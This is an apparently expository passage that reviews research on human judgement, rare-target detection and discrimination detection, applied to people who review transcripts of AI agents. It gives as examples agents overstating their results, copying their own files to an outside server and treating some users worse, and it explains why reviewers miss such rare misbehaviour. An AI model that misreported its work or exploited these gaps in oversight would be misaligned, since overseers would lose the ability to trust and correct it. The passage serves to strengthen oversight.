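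One remedy is to replace the judge with a formula fitted to the judge's own past answers, which psychologists call bootstrapping. This removes the judge's inconsistency, but also anything useful that the judge noticed and the formula omits. If C were 0.2 in the example, the second half of the equation would add 0.11 and the reviewer would reach 0.33, better than the formula's 0.28. The reviewer and the formula do equally well when C is about 0.10.

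Karelaia and Hogarth found this trade-off in practice. For novices, C averaged 0.03 and the formulas beat the judges by 0.11. For experts, C averaged 0.17 and the formulas' advantage shrank to 0.01. These figures make the formulas look somewhat better than they are, because the formulas were not tested on new cases. Even so, they suggest that a scoring sheet with fixed weights would help a new reviewer more than an experienced one who notices things not on the sheet.

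### How well people do

Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 tasks. On average, accuracy was 0.55, matching was 0.81, consistency was 0.80 and predictability was 0.79. G × Rₛ averaged 0.66, so people typically achieved about two-thirds of the accuracy that linear use of the cues allowed.

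Misbehaviour is much harder to predict from weak signs than the outcomes in these tasks were from their cues. With the same skill, a reviewer whose cues have an Rₑ of 0.4 would reach an accuracy of 0.26. A reviewer with only the notice in the invented example, which correlates at 0.07 with overstatement, would reach about 0.05. Reviewers may also be less skilled when outcomes are harder to predict. In the 45 field studies with the necessary data, people were less consistent when outcomes were less predictable, although across all the tasks they matched the weights and applied them about as well whether the outcome was hard or easy to predict.

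More cues also made the weights harder to match:

| Number of cues | Tasks | Matching (G) | Accuracy (rₐ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| More than 3 | 97 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

These comparisons are between different experiments, so something other than the number of cues may explain part of the gap. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which covers 31 studies with 1,151 participants, argues that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and similar flaws, and that this may have led to wrong conclusions about which conditions affect accuracy. The overall averages are more reliable than the differences between types of task.

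### Cues that are hard to learn

People give better cues more weight. In a 1962 experiment that Holzworth summarises, ninth-grade students relied on each of three cues in proportion to how well it predicted the outcome. But people also rely too much on weak cues. When Brehmer had 96 high-school students learn to predict an outcome from a single cue, their predictions followed the cue more closely than the outcomes did, and the gap was larger for weaker cues.

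Irrelevant cues make it harder to use relevant ones. John Castellan gave 595 undergraduates 400 trials each and varied how many irrelevant cues appeared beside a relevant one. The irrelevant cues made predictions worse, especially when the relevant cue was only moderately predictive. The harm shrank with practice but never disappeared. A transcript contains hundreds of irrelevant details, so this is a serious obstacle for a reviewer.

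M. Bauer found in 1972 that people underestimated how well the rarer of two cues predicted an outcome and overestimated how well the more common one did. When they could bet on the outcome after either cue, they tended to choose the more common cue, regardless of which was more reliable. A reviewer might likewise neglect a phrase that appears in one transcript in 200, even if it is the best available sign of misbehaviour.

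People also learn at different speeds depending on the shape of the relationship between cue and outcome. They learn fastest when the outcome rises with the cue, more slowly when it falls, and most slowly when the relationship is curved. Brehmer attributes this to people testing possible rules in a fixed order, starting with a rising straight line and leaving U-shaped curves until last. Cues in transcripts might be curved too. For example, an agent's final report might be suspicious when it is either very short or very long.

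Curved rules are hard to apply as well as to discover. In another of Brehmer's experiments, people assigned numbers to lines according to set rules, and they still did better with straight-line rules than with curved ones. Training and instructions help to some extent. Hammond and Summers gave 30 people one straight-line cue and one curved cue that together determined the outcome exactly. People made better use of the curved cue with practice, and their performance depended on their instructions. J. A. Sniezek and colleagues found that people could use falling relationships immediately after a thorough explanation.

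Misleading labels can undo such explanations. P. M. Miller told 444 people, including 49 clinicians and 49 statisticians, how strongly each of three cues correlated with students' examination results. Some cues had false labels that made their correlations seem illogical. Everyone except the statisticians predicted less accurately when the labels conflicted with the correlations, even though they knew the correct figures. Cues in transcripts always have a meaning, so a reviewer may know that a polite apology predicts misconduct and still treat it as reassuring.

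### Finding cues that nobody has named

In most of these experiments, the researcher points out the cues and participants only have to learn their weights, but a reviewer often has to find the cues first. Klayman (1988), in *Cue Discovery in Probabilistic Environments*, tested whether people can find cues themselves. In two studies, 36 college students learned to predict the behaviour of a computer-controlled display that depended on four to six cues, several of which nobody had identified for them. The students discovered cues by comparing their predictions with what happened, and did so more effectively when they could design their own experiments.

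Choosing which cases to look at also helped in a 1977 experiment by L. A. Lindberg and Brehmer. Participants could pick combinations of cues in any order, and they chose to examine one cue at a time. Someone who only reads finished transcripts cannot do this, because several features usually differ between transcripts. A reviewer can isolate a single feature by rerunning the agent with one sentence of its instructions changed, as Ghosh did.

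Klayman also distinguishes outcomes that are unpredictable because of an unknown cue from outcomes that contain random error. Random error may make cues harder to discover, although people still discover them. Agents' behaviour probably contains both kinds of unpredictability. Some runs go wrong because of a trigger nobody has noticed, and others differ only because language models generate text partly at random. A reviewer who looks for a trigger behind every unexplained failure will sometimes be looking for one that does not exist.

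Some evidence suggests that people gain from working with raw material. In tasks with more than three cues, Karelaia and Hogarth report an average accuracy of 0.62 when judges inferred the cues themselves and 0.46 when the researcher supplied the cue values. Across all tasks, C was also higher when judges inferred the cues, which suggests that they picked up information the researchers had not recorded. The 0.62 figure comes from only 27 tasks, which differed from the others in many ways. Still, the result is a reason to let reviewers read some transcripts in full instead of giving them only a sheet of extracted features.

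### Outcomes or information about the cues

Hammond and his colleagues repeatedly found that people learn better from other kinds of feedback than from finding out whether they were right. In 1965, F. J. Todd and Hammond showed 72 undergraduates cards with a circle on the front and a number on the back. The students estimated the number from the size of the circle, the position of a line across it and the position of a pointer on its edge. Some saw the right number after each estimate. Others saw how much they relied on each cue compared with how well it predicted the number, and a third group received both kinds of feedback. According to Holzworth, the comparison helped more than the right answers, and giving both was no better than giving the comparison alone. In a 1973 experiment with 30 undergraduates, Hammond, Summers and D. H. Deane found that right answers made performance worse.

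This is because a single outcome reveals little about an unreliable cue. When Rₑ is 0.4, the cues account for only 16% of the variation in outcomes. Most surprises are then noise, and a person who changes their rule after each one becomes inconsistent. In a 1976 study of 160 undergraduates, N. Schmitt and colleagues confirmed that learning the outcomes lowered consistency, while information about the task improved matching.

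How much does information about the cues help? Karelaia and Hogarth compared accuracy in the first and last blocks of trials. Some tasks appear in more than one row of this table because participants received several kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Tasks | Accuracy at first | Gain | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How cues relate to outcomes | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
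| How the judge used the cues | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Outcomes | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The gain from information about the cues, nearly double the gain from outcomes, overstates the benefit because people who received that information started from a lower level and had more room to improve. They did not end up ahead. After allowing for starting level and features of the task, Karelaia and Hogarth found that information about the cues added 0.08 to 0.12 to the improvement in G × Rₛ, while outcomes had no detectable effect. With an Rₑ of 0.4, the benefit from cue information would raise a reviewer's accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.05. When they analysed accuracy directly, information about the cues had no statistically significant effect.

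The benefit is also less certain when cues and outcomes are yes-or-no, as many features of transcripts are. Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, gave people the right answer on every trial and added periodic messages about their performance, the cues or both. In Holzworth's summary of the published results from 972 students, none of these messages helped, and all except the percentage of correct answers did harm. Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, offer an explanation from three further experiments. Extra feedback can help with yes-or-no cues if it lets people work out which outcome each cue points to. A reviewer should therefore find it more useful to be told that overstatement is twice as common when the notice is present than to be given a correlation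 of 0.07.

### What transcript reviewers find out

Participants in these experiments usually learn the right answer within seconds. A reviewer who passes a transcript as harmless seldom learns anything more about it. If the agent did misbehave, the damage may appear months later or never, and if it does appear, people may not connect it with that transcript.

Flagged transcripts are different, because somebody is likely to investigate them. This makes the feedback misleading as well as scarce. The lenient and strict reviewers of the company's 1,000 transcripts, whose sensitivity was about the same, show how:

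| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts flagged | 130 | 42 |
| Flags that were right | 34 (26%) | 23 (55%) |
| Overstatements passed | 8 | 19 |

If colleagues investigate only the flagged transcripts, the figures in the last row stay unknown. The strict reviewer then appears twice as accurate, despite missing more than twice as many overstatements. A reviewer who uses this evidence to try to improve will flag fewer transcripts.

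Reviewers who investigate only flagged transcripts also cannot learn how well a cue predicts misbehaviour. Suppose a reviewer flags every transcript with an overconfident final message and passes the rest. The investigations reveal the rate of overstatement with that cue but not the rate without it, so nobody can calculate the contingency difference. The reviewer will keep trusting the cue as long as some of the flags turn out to be right, even if overstatement is just as common in the other transcripts.

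Reviewers' own confidence can't replace the missing answers. In a 1976 experiment with 50 undergraduates, which Holzworth also lists, people's confidence was strongly related to how well they believed they had done but not to how well they had actually done. Investigators' answers can also be wrong. T. Connolly and V. Miklausich found in 1973 that people performed worse when the answers they received contained more errors, mainly because they became less consistent.

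Gaube and colleagues apply Brunswik's lens model and signal detection theory to the oversight of AI. In their framework, overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to step in. Oversight succeeds when cues are available, detected and correctly interpreted. These three conditions correspond to terms in the lens equation. Unavailable cues lower Rₑ. If the overseer overlooks a cue, its weight is zero, which lowers G. Misinterpreting a cue also lowers G.

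To help overseers interpret cues, Gaube and colleagues recommend clear standards, training, explanations of why a cue is informative and feedback on past outcomes. The cue-learning experiments support explanations more strongly than feedback. The framework has had only limited testing. Its developers turned it into a template for documenting who oversees a system and how, and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The template therefore seems to help people plan oversight, but its developers did not measure whether it helps overseers detect more problems.

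A company can fill part of the gap by investigating a random sample of the transcripts that reviewers pass, but this takes a lot of work when misbehaviour is rare. The lenient reviewer passed 870 transcripts, 8 of which contained overstatements, and a colleague would have to recheck about 270 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 8. Mixing in transcripts for which the company already knows the correct verdict takes less work, and immediate feedback on these may also reduce the share of rare targets that reviewers miss.

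## Why people miss rare targets

Known examples of misbehaviour may help reviewers because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues demonstrated it with volunteers who searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. According to Wolfe's account in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the volunteers missed about 20% of the weapons when 20 of 40 bags held one, and about 40% when the same 20 weapons were spread among 1,000 bags.

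Misses can double like this without any loss of sensitivity (d-prime), the ability to tell weapons from harmless objects. The false-alarm rates in this table are invented:

| | Weapon in 50% of bags | Weapon in 2% of bags |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 60% |
| False alarms | 10% | 3% |
| Sensitivity (d-prime) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Criterion | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Only the criterion, how much evidence the volunteers demand, differs between the two columns.

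Some extra strictness makes sense when targets are rare. In 1,000 bags with 20 weapons, the lenient criterion would find 16 weapons and raise 98 false alarms, while the strict one would find 12 and raise 29. Someone who only wanted to minimise errors would be even stricter and miss about 78% of the weapons. The strict criterion in the table is best if a miss is about nine times as bad as a false alarm, but most people would say that missing a bomb or a cancer is much worse than that.

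### A stricter criterion

Most of the evidence suggests that people miss rare targets because their criterion becomes stricter. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between performance with rare targets (1–30% of images) and performance with common ones (40–60%). On average, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare. Their sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which chance could explain. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

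Feedback after every image made the shift larger, by nearly one standard deviation. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested this directly. Drivers watched clips from dashboard cameras, each a third of a second long, and reported whether they saw a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. Each row of the table shows a different group of 16 people:

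| | Hazards missed when 50% of clips had one | Hazards missed when 4% did |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| Feedback only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| No feedback on single clips | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| Feedback after every clip, with a chance to correct the answer first | 18.0% | 34.1% |

Without feedback on individual clips, the prevalence effect was too small to distinguish from chance. With full feedback, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% as hazards became rare, and sensitivity hardly changed.

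In a further experiment with full feedback, people missed 36.6% of hazards when 10% of clips contained a hazard and 56.9% when 1% did. Each person saw only five hazards at the lower rate, so the 56.9% figure is rough. Kosovicheva and her colleagues warned half of these participants that people often miss rare events and told them to look carefully, but the warning made no significant difference.

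### Quitting early and slips of the hand

People also stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that the time people took to answer "no target" changed with prevalence, as did their criterion for calling an object a target. The time they took to report a target stayed the same. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that rarity affects two separate thresholds, one for calling an object a target and one for giving up the search.

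Eye-tracking evidence supports the second threshold. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that radiologists never look at the area around more than a third of the cancers they miss. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that two earlier attempts to show searchers which parts of the image they had not yet looked at neither made the search more thorough nor reduced the prevalence effect. Making people wait before they answer didn't remove the effect either.

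Some misses may happen because a person who has pressed "no" dozens of times in a row sees the target and presses "no" anyway. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and food. Half of them could press a key during the next picture to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Misses, no correction possible | Misses before corrections | Misses after corrections |
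|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The last two columns show the group that could correct its answers. This group caught most of its misses at the lowest prevalence, and 94% of its corrections fixed misses. People who could not make corrections also slowed down after missing a rare tool, so they had probably noticed the miss even though nobody told them about it.

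Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect when people can correct their answers. The driving clips are evidence against this as a general rule, since people who could correct their answers still missed 34.1% of rare hazards. People spent less than three seconds on average on each tool picture, which stayed on the screen until they answered, so hasty keypresses were a likely mistake. The driving clips disappeared after a third of a second, so anyone who had not recognised the hazard by then would not have known to correct their answer.

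Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that the prevalence effect explained radiologists' errors. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, which is too long for slips of the hand to matter much, and a large 2003 study had found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy.

### Tests at work and in a game

Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe later tested radiologists during their ordinary work (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). They slipped 100 cases, half of them with cancer, into the workflow of a Boston breast-screening service at a rate of one or two a week, so that cancer remained rare. A comparison group read all 100 cases in a single session. Scientific American reports that the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session.

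The result indicates that the effect doesn't depend on hasty keypresses or on volunteers with nothing at stake. But the clinic and the session differed in more than prevalence. Readers in the session knew they were in a study and had no other work to do at the same time, which could also have made them more careful. Wolfe estimates that rarity may explain about half of the cancers missed in screening.

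Very low rates are hard to study in a laboratory because each participant would have to examine thousands of images to encounter a few targets. For their paper *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs used data from millions of searches in the smartphone game Airport Scanner. In the game, players search simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for items ranging from water bottles to dynamite, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found a smaller share of the items that appeared less often, and a logarithmic curve relating detection to frequency accounted for 92% of the variation between items. On such a curve, detection falls by as many percentage points when frequency drops from 1% to 0.1% as when it drops from 10% to 1%. Mitroff and Biggs call detection of the rarest items "catastrophically low".

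Players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so unfamiliarity may partly explain why they missed them more often. Either way, the frequency of each kind of target matters, not just the overall frequency. A reviewer who regularly finds agents overstating their results could still be poor at noticing an agent that copies its own files to an outside server, if that happens only once in 10,000 runs.

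### Pooled labels and the 2026 field experiment

If one person misses many rare targets, an organisation can ask several people and combine their answers. This works only if each of them is right more often than not. For seven people who err independently and miss targets equally often, the majority's errors are as follows:

| Each person misses | A majority of seven misses |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3% |
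| 35% | 20% |
| 51% | 52% |
| 60% | 71% |

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined data from an earlier experiment in which undergraduates sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and other cells. When 10% of the images showed blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average, and majority votes of seven students missed more. When 25% or 50% of the images showed blasts, majority votes did better than individuals.

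The researchers then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. Two-thirds of the images in each contest were ones for which the platform wanted labels. Blasts made up 20% of these in every condition, and participants received no feedback on them. The other third were images with known answers. Participants received feedback on these, and their results on them determined who won prizes. The researchers divided the platform's users at random into four groups, from which 290 people took part, and varied two things:

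- the share of blasts among the feedback images, which was either 20% or 50%
- the form of the answer, which was either yes or no, or a probability that the participant set with a slider.

When 50% of the feedback images were blasts, blasts made up 30% of all the images a person saw, up from 20%. The experiment therefore changed both what people learned from feedback and how often they saw a blast.

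When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells, whichever form of answer they used. When 50% showed blasts, individuals missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two rates much closer together. The error rates for labels pooled from nine people changed in the same directions. Balanced feedback therefore shifted the criterion towards reporting a blast, as the prevalence effect would predict.

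Asking for probabilities improved individuals' labels only a little, but it improved the pooled labels a lot. Suppose four people think an image is 60% likely to show a blast and five think it is 45% likely. A majority vote gives "no", but the average is 52%, which gives "yes", because averaging keeps the difference between a doubtful "no" and a confident one.

The researchers also corrected the probabilities by a method called recalibration, which uses the images with known answers to estimate how far stated probabilities are from the truth. If p is the stated probability and f the corrected one, then

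ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

where α stretches or compresses the probabilities and β moves them all up or down. The researchers fitted α and β first to each person separately and then again to the averages of nine people. The results when 20% of the feedback images showed blasts were:

| Labels | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes or no | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | below 3% |
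| Nine people, each person's probabilities recalibrated | about 55% | below 3% |
| The same, with the average recalibrated too | about 9% | about 3% |

Averaging the nine people's uncorrected probabilities led to fewer missed blasts than using the yes-or-no labels, but more than using the labels in the last row. The table does not include this average.

Correcting each person's answers made things worse because it left the average too cautious. Someone who finds the cells hard to tell apart, and who knows that only one in five is a blast, should seldom give a probability above 50%, so the correction made individuals appropriately cautious. But the average of nine cautious answers is also cautious, even though nine people together have much more evidence than one. In one set of labels, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% showed blasts. Recalibrating the average moved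 many such images above 50%.

In a batch of 1,000 images with 200 blasts, the nine-person yes-or-no labels would miss 56 blasts, while the fully recalibrated labels would miss about 18 and raise about 24 false alarms. The recalibrated labels have a d-prime of about 3.2, compared with about 1.5 for one person, so pooling and recalibration together improved discrimination between blasts and other images rather than only trading misses for false alarms.

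Epping and colleagues also trained image-recognition models on the labels, and the models largely reproduced the labels' errors. Models trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts. A company that trains an automated judge on its reviewers' verdicts could see the same kind of result.

The experiment was limited to one task with two possible answers and two rates of blasts in the feedback, and its participants chose which contests to enter. A prevalence of 20% is also far above the rate of most serious misbehaviour. Recalibration needs enough known positives to fit the correction, and the platform had 116 different images of blasts for this.

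### Extra targets, second readers and forced choices

Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in 2007, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one remedy increased the detection of rare targets. It inserted short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

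Becker and colleagues tested a variation that scattered known targets through the task. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. In another block, the students also saw 50 extra displays with feedback. These came either in one burst, with a T in half of them, or scattered through the task, with a T in every one. Students found a larger share of the ordinary Ts with either version, and the scattered version worked at least as well as the burst. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment, the hit rate for the letter that appeared most often in the extra displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. It is encouraging that false alarms did not increase, but a T is easy to tell from an L once a person looks at it, and ambiguous material leaves more room for false alarms.

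The benefit also depended on the kind of target. When students searched for both Ts and Os and all the extra targets were of one kind, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at letters resembling the extra targets, which may explain the difference. Mixing known examples of overstatement in with a reviewer's transcripts may therefore not help the reviewer detect sabotage.

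A second reader is the main alternative to inserting known cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. How much a second reader helps depends on whether the two miss the same targets. If each misses 30% of targets, only 9% will get past both when their misses are independent, but 30% will when they miss the same ones. If a flag from either reader is enough, a second reader also adds false alarms. Two readers who each wrongly flag 3% of harmless cases, independently of each other, would together flag 5.9%.

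In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe tested whether people miss the same targets repeatedly by showing them the same displays twice. With clearly visible letters, missing a target once did not predict missing it again, so a second look would catch most misses. With faint letters on a noisy background, people missed some targets repeatedly. Software that guided people's attention around the display without information about its contents did not help, but software that had the locations of all the letters reduced the repeated misses.

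Changing the question can remove the prevalence effect, but it also creates many false alarms. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect disappeared, and people often picked the real target when there was one. They also had to pick something from every display without a target. The effect came back when other researchers added a second question, which asked whether the chosen item really was a target. Asking a reviewer to choose the most suspicious of every 20 transcripts would produce a steady supply of cases for closer study, but if misbehaviour is rare, most of them would be innocent.

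### From images to transcripts

There is little direct evidence about text. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) reports an experiment in which participants did simulated office work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer, much as in Airport Scanner. According to the security company Kaspersky, the study had only 33 participants, all students. Each person in the 1% group would have received three attacks, so the 1% result is based on a few dozen attack emails at most.

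Sawyer and Hancock point out that the better an automatic filter removes attacks, the rarer the remaining ones are and the more likely people are to miss them. A filter that sends suspicious transcripts to a reviewer has the opposite effect. If a second reviewer read only the 130 transcripts that the lenient reviewer flagged, about one in four would contain an overstatement, instead of one in 24. But the second reviewer would never see the overstatements that the first did not flag.

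Some causes of the prevalence effect probably apply to transcript review more than others. Slips of the hand should matter little when a reviewer spends minutes on a transcript and can return to it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that screening images, unlike the brief signals in older studies of attention, stay in view until the expert moves on. The same is true of transcripts. Early quitting could be a bigger problem than it is with images, because a radiologist can take in much of a scan at a glance, while a reviewer who skims the last third of a long transcript has not read it.

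Of the causes of missed targets, a stricter criterion is the hardest to predict in transcript review, because it depends on feedback, which reviewers seldom receive. Without feedback, people can even become more lenient about what counts as a target and flag more. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues asked people to sort coloured dots, threatening faces and proposals for scientific experiments. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous ones unethical. A reviewer who has seen no serious misbehaviour for weeks might similarly begin to flag harmless awkwardness. However, Caruso and colleagues describe several later search tasks in which people without feedback did not become stricter, but did not reliably become more lenient either. Epping and colleagues also caution that the effect may take a different form in content moderation.

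Either kind of drift can distort a comparison between groups of transcripts. If a reviewer reads all the transcripts with the notice first and then all those without it, the reviewer's criterion may change between the two groups. The flag rates would then differ even if the agent behaved the same way in both. Shuffling the transcripts together prevents this. To detect drift over weeks, a company could periodically slip the same few borderline transcripts into the queue and check whether the verdicts change.

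## Unfairness that shows only when cases are put side by side

A reviewer who finds a plausible innocent explanation for every transcript can miss a pattern that no innocent explanation fits. Psychologists have studied this problem in research on sex discrimination in pay. In the 1980s, Faye Crosby led research on 182 men and 163 women with comparable jobs, education and training. According to Gilbert's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, the women earned significantly less on average, and most of them considered sex discrimination a serious social problem. Only 13 thought that both they and women in general were underpaid.

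A woman who knows little more than her own salary has too little evidence to tell whether she is being discriminated against, because a single low salary can have many causes. Crosby and her colleagues then tested whether people notice discrimination when they know everybody's salary.

### Ten departments in one table

In experiments that Crosby's group first published in 1986, students received data on a hypothetical company that discriminated against women in all ten of its departments. Half saw everyone's sex, performance and salary in one large table, and the other half saw the same data one department at a time. Gilbert reports that the students with the large table were much more likely to spot the discrimination.

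The Los Angeles Times' *Brain's Use of Shortcuts Can Be a Route to Bias* (1995) describes a version in which researchers told male undergraduates at Yale to look for unfair salaries. The women were paid 80% as much as comparable men. Students saw nothing unfair when they compared one man with one woman at a time, but easily spotted the pattern when they saw all the salaries together. Neither account gives figures for how much easier the pattern was to spot this way, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size.

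A hypothetical company with six departments, each with one man and one woman, shows why the pairs are unconvincing. Performance ratings run from 1 to 5, and pay is in thousands of dollars.

| Department | Years of experience (man / woman) | Rating (man / woman) | Pay (man / woman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 / 8 | 3 / 4 | 60 / 54 |
| B | 6 / 9 | 5 / 3 | 52 / 48 |
| C | 10 / 7 | 3 / 4 | 55 / 51 |
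| D | 5 / 8 | 4 / 3 | 47 / 44 |
| E | 9 / 6 | 2 / 4 | 50 / 46 |
| F | 6 / 10 | 5 / 4 | 54 / 51 |
| Average | 8 / 8 | 3.7 / 3.7 | 53 / 49 |

In department A, the man earns more and has more experience, so the company may reward experience. In department B, the man has less experience but a better rating, so the company may reward performance. Either explanation is reasonable for one department but fails in the next. Neither explains the overall pay gap, because on average the men and women are equally experienced and equally good at their jobs.

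If sex made no difference to pay, the man would be the better paid of the two in about half of the departments. He would be ahead in all six by chance one time in 64, and in all ten departments of a company like Crosby's one time in 1,024. Knowing only who earns more in one department can at most double the odds that the company favours men. Someone who keeps count across six departments can double the odds six times, but someone who explains away each department before moving to the next never gets past the first doubling. This may have happened to the students who saw one department at a time, although they also had more to remember.

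Some kinds of discrimination are visible even within a department. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (Christel Rutte and colleagues, 1994) followed up Crosby's work. Participants saw the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments, with either the women or the men underpaid for their qualifications. They easily detected the discrimination when the better-qualified gender in a department earned less. They found it harder to detect when pay followed the order of qualifications within each department and only the size of the difference was unfair. They also judged the discrimination more unfair when it hurt women. Two further experiments in *Detecting Salary Discrimination Against Male and Female Managers* (Rutte and Messick, 1996) confirmed that the amount and format of information both affect judgements of fairness.

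The same choice of format arises in real disputes. *Gender-Based Pay Gaps* (Ferree and McQuillan, 1998) describes a salary study at a state university's medical and dental school. The vice president wanted to know, "Did I have a bad actor here?", so the administration favoured comparing individual women with the most similar men. A committee of women faculty wanted to fit one formula to men's salaries across the school and check whether it also described women's salaries.

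Comparing individuals works badly when unfairness is small and widespread. Suppose salaries typically differ from a pay formula by 10% for legitimate reasons, and every woman earns 5% less than she should. Few individual women would stand out, because 5% is only half of the ordinary variation. But the average of 100 women's salaries would typically vary by only 1%, so a 5% shortfall in the average would be easy to see. Flagging suspicious transcripts one by one has the same weakness if a model treats one group of users slightly worse every time.

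### Judging from half of the outcomes

Comparing cases does not help if half of them are missing. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, ran ten experiments in which people judged whether a decision-maker had discriminated. In one, 448 Americans read about a school principal who hired half of the applicants for teaching jobs. Women made up 20% of the applicants and were as well qualified as the men. Some participants learned that 20% of the hired applicants were women, and others learned that 20% of the rejected applicants were women. Either figure implies the other, and together they show that the principal hired women and men at the same rate.

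Participants who saw the hired applicants thought the principal had discriminated against women, while those who saw the rejected applicants thought he had discriminated against men. Hsee and Li found the same effect in other settings, including some where the decision-maker did favour one group. In the table, a rating of 5 means no discrimination, and higher ratings mean discrimination against the smaller group.

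| Decision | Rating after seeing who was accepted or kept | Rating after seeing who was rejected or laid off |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring teachers, no discrimination | 5.64 | 4.53 |
| Layoffs that hurt the smaller group | 8.07 | 6.57 |
| Layoffs that favoured the smaller group | 5.51 | 4.36 |
| College admissions, no discrimination, participants told to think about the case | 5.55 | 4.72 |
| The same admissions, participants told to work out the missing figures | 4.97 | 4.95 |

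People responded to real discrimination, giving higher ratings when the layoffs hurt the smaller group than when they favoured it. But what people saw could still mislead them. In the third row, the smaller group made up 30% of the staff and 50% of those who kept their jobs. Participants who saw the 50% figure still leaned towards thinking the company had discriminated against that group.

Hsee and Li attribute the effect to people overlooking the figures they are not shown and comparing the figures they are shown with an even split. When the researchers asked a separate sample what share of the hired or rejected teachers should ideally be women, the median answer was 50%, even though only 20% of the applicants were women. In another experiment, the effect disappeared when the two groups were equally large to begin with.

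In one of the experiments, 95.8% of participants understood the case and could work out the missing figures when asked. The effect was just as clear among them, so poor arithmetic does not explain the results. Asking people to calculate the missing numbers could be a remedy. It removed the effect, whereas general advice to think about the case did not (last two rows of the table).

Hsee and Li also give an example in which looking only at who was hired makes the wrong firm seem unfair to women. Two firms each hire half of their applicants. Women make up 30% of those hired at firm A and 40% at firm B, so firm A looks worse. But women are only 10% of those rejected at firm A and 60% at firm B. Firm A therefore hired 75% of its female applicants and 44% of the men, while firm B hired 40% of the women and 60% of the men.

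Someone who reads only a model's refusals has the same problem as the people who saw only rejected applicants. If 80% of the refused requests are in English, the model may seem strict with English speakers, even if 80% of the answered requests are in English too.

### Detecting bias and assuming it

A person who reports discrimination may have recognised it or only expected it. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection theory to separate the two in judgements about pay rises. Participants first learned a company's standard for awarding pay rises, which was based on employees' scores on three criteria, and had to correctly predict 18 of 20 consecutive decisions. They then saw 256 close decisions, each with the employee's scores, name and portrait, and flagged those that might be biased.

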